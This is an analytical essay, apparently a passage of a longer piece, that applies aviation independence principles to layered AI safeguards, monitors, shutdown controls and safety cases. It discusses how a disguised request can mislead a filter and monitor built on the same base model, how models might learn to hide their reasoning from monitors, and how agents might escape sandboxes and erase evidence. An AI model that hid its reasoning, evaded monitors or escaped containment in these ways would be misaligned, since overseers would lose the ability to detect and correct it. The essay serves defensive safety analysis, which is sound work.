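| The monitor catches what both filters miss | All three follow one written policy, which omits a kind of harm | A fixed limit on whom the assistant can email | Harmful text that the user reads on screen |
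| The monitor does not repeat the assistant's mistakes | Both come from one base model, and the same disguised request misleads both | A monitor from another developer | Errors common to both developers' models |
| The test set would reveal joint misses | The labelling model also chose the test inputs | Outside testers write some of the inputs | Attacks that the testers did not think of |

For each principle, the developer should ask whether the layers share a model, training data, labels, a specification, or the computers they run on. "Don't know" is a likely answer for a safeguard bought from another company, and it belongs in the last column. The developer should then start from each shared element and trace which principles it affects, since a policy document or a labelling model may affect principles that nobody had linked to it.

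The Certification Management Team wants designers to use diversity to address a particular weakness, not to make things "different just for the sake of being different". Buying the monitor from another developer may help with the third row but won't help with the second if the new monitor follows the same policy. The authorities also give equal attention to a system that stops working and one that does the wrong thing. A stack of safeguards has to be checked for both, because it can reduce joint misses by refusing nearly everything.

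Some of OpenAI's recent measures look like protections from such a worksheet. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning depends on the model writing down what it intends, so training could make the monitor less reliable even if nobody changes the monitor itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants to hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score it during training, which gives the model less incentive to learn to disguise that reasoning. OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, so that an agent that escapes can't erase the evidence.

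A third measure concerns the response to an alarm. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has built a control that stops a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models and doesn't rely on each research project to provide its own shutdown. This gives the response the kind of independence that aviation authorities expect of a monitor.

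Other dependencies may be growing. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and it already uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of its sandboxes. If the attacker, defender and tester come from one family of models, they may overlook the same hole. A hole the models find is still real, but their failure to find one is weaker evidence of security than the same failure by an unrelated tester.

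### How far does the aviation analogy go?

A weakness in a language model is more like a development error than a worn bearing, because every copy has it from the day of release. Constant failure rates and hours of operation are therefore of little use in analyzing it.

Those concepts do suit the servers. Suppose that both filters run on one machine, which crashes once in 1,000 hours, and that inputs then pass unfiltered for ten hours before anyone notices. For about 1 per cent of the time the monitor is the only protection, which adds

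0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴

to the joint miss rate. That is a hundred times the figure for three independent safeguards. It is also a latent failure of the kind that aircraft engineers know well, and the same remedies apply, such as an alert or a self-test every minute.

Attackers search for inputs that will defeat a safeguard, whereas weather does not search for the combination of conditions that will defeat an aircraft. If the safeguards together miss one harmful input in a thousand, someone who tries 3,000 unrelated ones has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker would probably need fewer attempts, because each refusal gives a hint about what to change. After one success, the attacker can reuse that input and publish it, and the safeguards will miss it close to 100 per cent of the time until the developer fixes the weakness.

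In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a search against the whole six-layer stack succeeded more often than tests of the separate layers had suggested. A joint miss rate measured on a fixed test set applies to users who are not adapting to the safeguards, so a developer should expect a higher rate under attack.

Aviation does have a method for one kind of attacker. The Certification Management Team includes the detonation of an explosive device among the particular risks that can defeat independence. Engineers assume that the device goes off and work out which systems would survive. A developer could likewise assume that an attacker has found an input that defeats every layer built on a particular base model, and work out which safeguards remain. In the imaginary assistant, the limit on email recipients would still hold.

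Aircraft makers must also revisit the assessment when they change a certified design. They can usually do this carefully, because an airliner type stays in service for decades and changes slowly. An AI developer may replace a model every few months, and a customer may not notice the change, as happened when a different version answered some of Yang's requests. If a developer can collect 10,000 new harmful inputs a day, testing a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 takes three days, and testing a rate of one in a million takes 300. A developer that replaces a layer every two months would never finish the second test on new inputs. Reusing old inputs is quicker, but the new layers may have been trained on them.

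For the same reason, a clean service record for last year's monitor doesn't automatically apply to its successor.

Simplicity remains a good argument for a few layers. The Certification Management Team's guidance on electronics leaves resistors and basic logic circuits out of the analysis of development errors, because engineers can test them completely, and puts processors in the group with the highest risk. A short list of permitted email addresses could also be simple enough to test completely. A neural network would belong in the same group as processors, or in one with even higher risk.

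People play a role similar to that of pilots. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and Help Net Security reports that teams receiving a serious alert should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Pausing by default is sensible, but it helps only against harm that takes more than about an hour. Pilots also depend on having enough time to respond, and can correct a fault at cruising altitude that would be fatal near the ground.

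The ban on catastrophic single failures transfers best to AI because applying it doesn't require estimating probabilities. For the worst kinds of harm, a developer can remove each shared element in turn, including the base model, the labels and the policy, and check that a safeguard that doesn't depend on it would still prevent the harm. AI has no equivalent of the aviation certification authority, which has to agree to any exceptions, and no settled way for outsiders to validate a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

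### What do developers and official bodies claim?

Defence in depth usually means several independent, overlapping layers of protection. Official and company statements generally endorse the layers but discuss their independence much less. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025), from an international project chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that developers are adopting the strategy to limit the effect of individual safeguard failures. It concludes that combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens overall protection. Most experiments on stacks also found some benefit, but that conclusion would hold for the imaginary stack whether its failure probability was one in a thousand or one in a million. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind also appeals to defence in depth in its plans against misuse.

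OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". This is weaker than independence, because a single cause could still disable several layers even if the developer doesn't rely on any one of them. OpenAI adds that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It also relies on different layers at different stages, and depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. An analysis that multiplies the layers' failure probabilities should therefore not give the alignment layer full credit at that stage.

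OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access, and internal safety bodies may review the decision. The stack is the right thing to evaluate, but OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves more room for judgement than a figure for the joint miss rate would.

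In late September 2026 OpenAI also explained how it wants to use safety cases when training its most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context, an idea borrowed from safety-critical industries. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as treating safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. Its guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

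The comparison slightly overstates the rigour of aviation. Aircraft safety cases are most rigorous about random hardware failures, and for shared development errors even the authorities rely on judgement. Those errors would also be the hardest part of an AI safety case, which would have less service experience to draw on.

### Should a safety case include probabilities?

Estimating probabilities is easier to justify for AI safeguards than for aircraft software, because safeguards fail often enough for the failures to be counted. Testing the imaginary stack on a few thousand harmful inputs would be enough to refute independence. Without an estimate, a reader may see three safeguards that each catch 99 per cent of harmful inputs and assume that about one in a million gets past all three. Estimates also help to identify which change to the stack would improve it most. Dung and Mai go further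 and claim that knowing which failures safety techniques share helps to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They want developers to proceed more cautiously if the techniques' failures turn out to be highly correlated.

The aviation authorities would object, since they ban probabilities for development errors. AI developers have extra reasons to be careful, because attackers and frequent updates can make a rate that was correct for the test wrong a week later. People may also repeat a number without its conditions. "Below one in 10,000" sounds like a property of the product, but it applies only to certain model versions on a certain set of inputs. Developers also have an interest in a low figure, and they usually choose the test.

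These objections rule out multiplying the layers' failure rates to get a single probability of catastrophe, because nobody can measure how the layers would behave in circumstances that have never occurred. They are much weaker against reporting a measured joint miss rate and its conditions. For the imaginary assistant, one could write: "Outside testers wrote 30,000 fraud requests, and none got past these versions of the three safeguards. We are 95 per cent confident that the joint miss rate for requests of this kind is below one in 10,000. It may be higher for attackers who adapt, and this claim no longer applies if any safeguard changes." The worksheet of shared elements would accompany the claim, without percentages.
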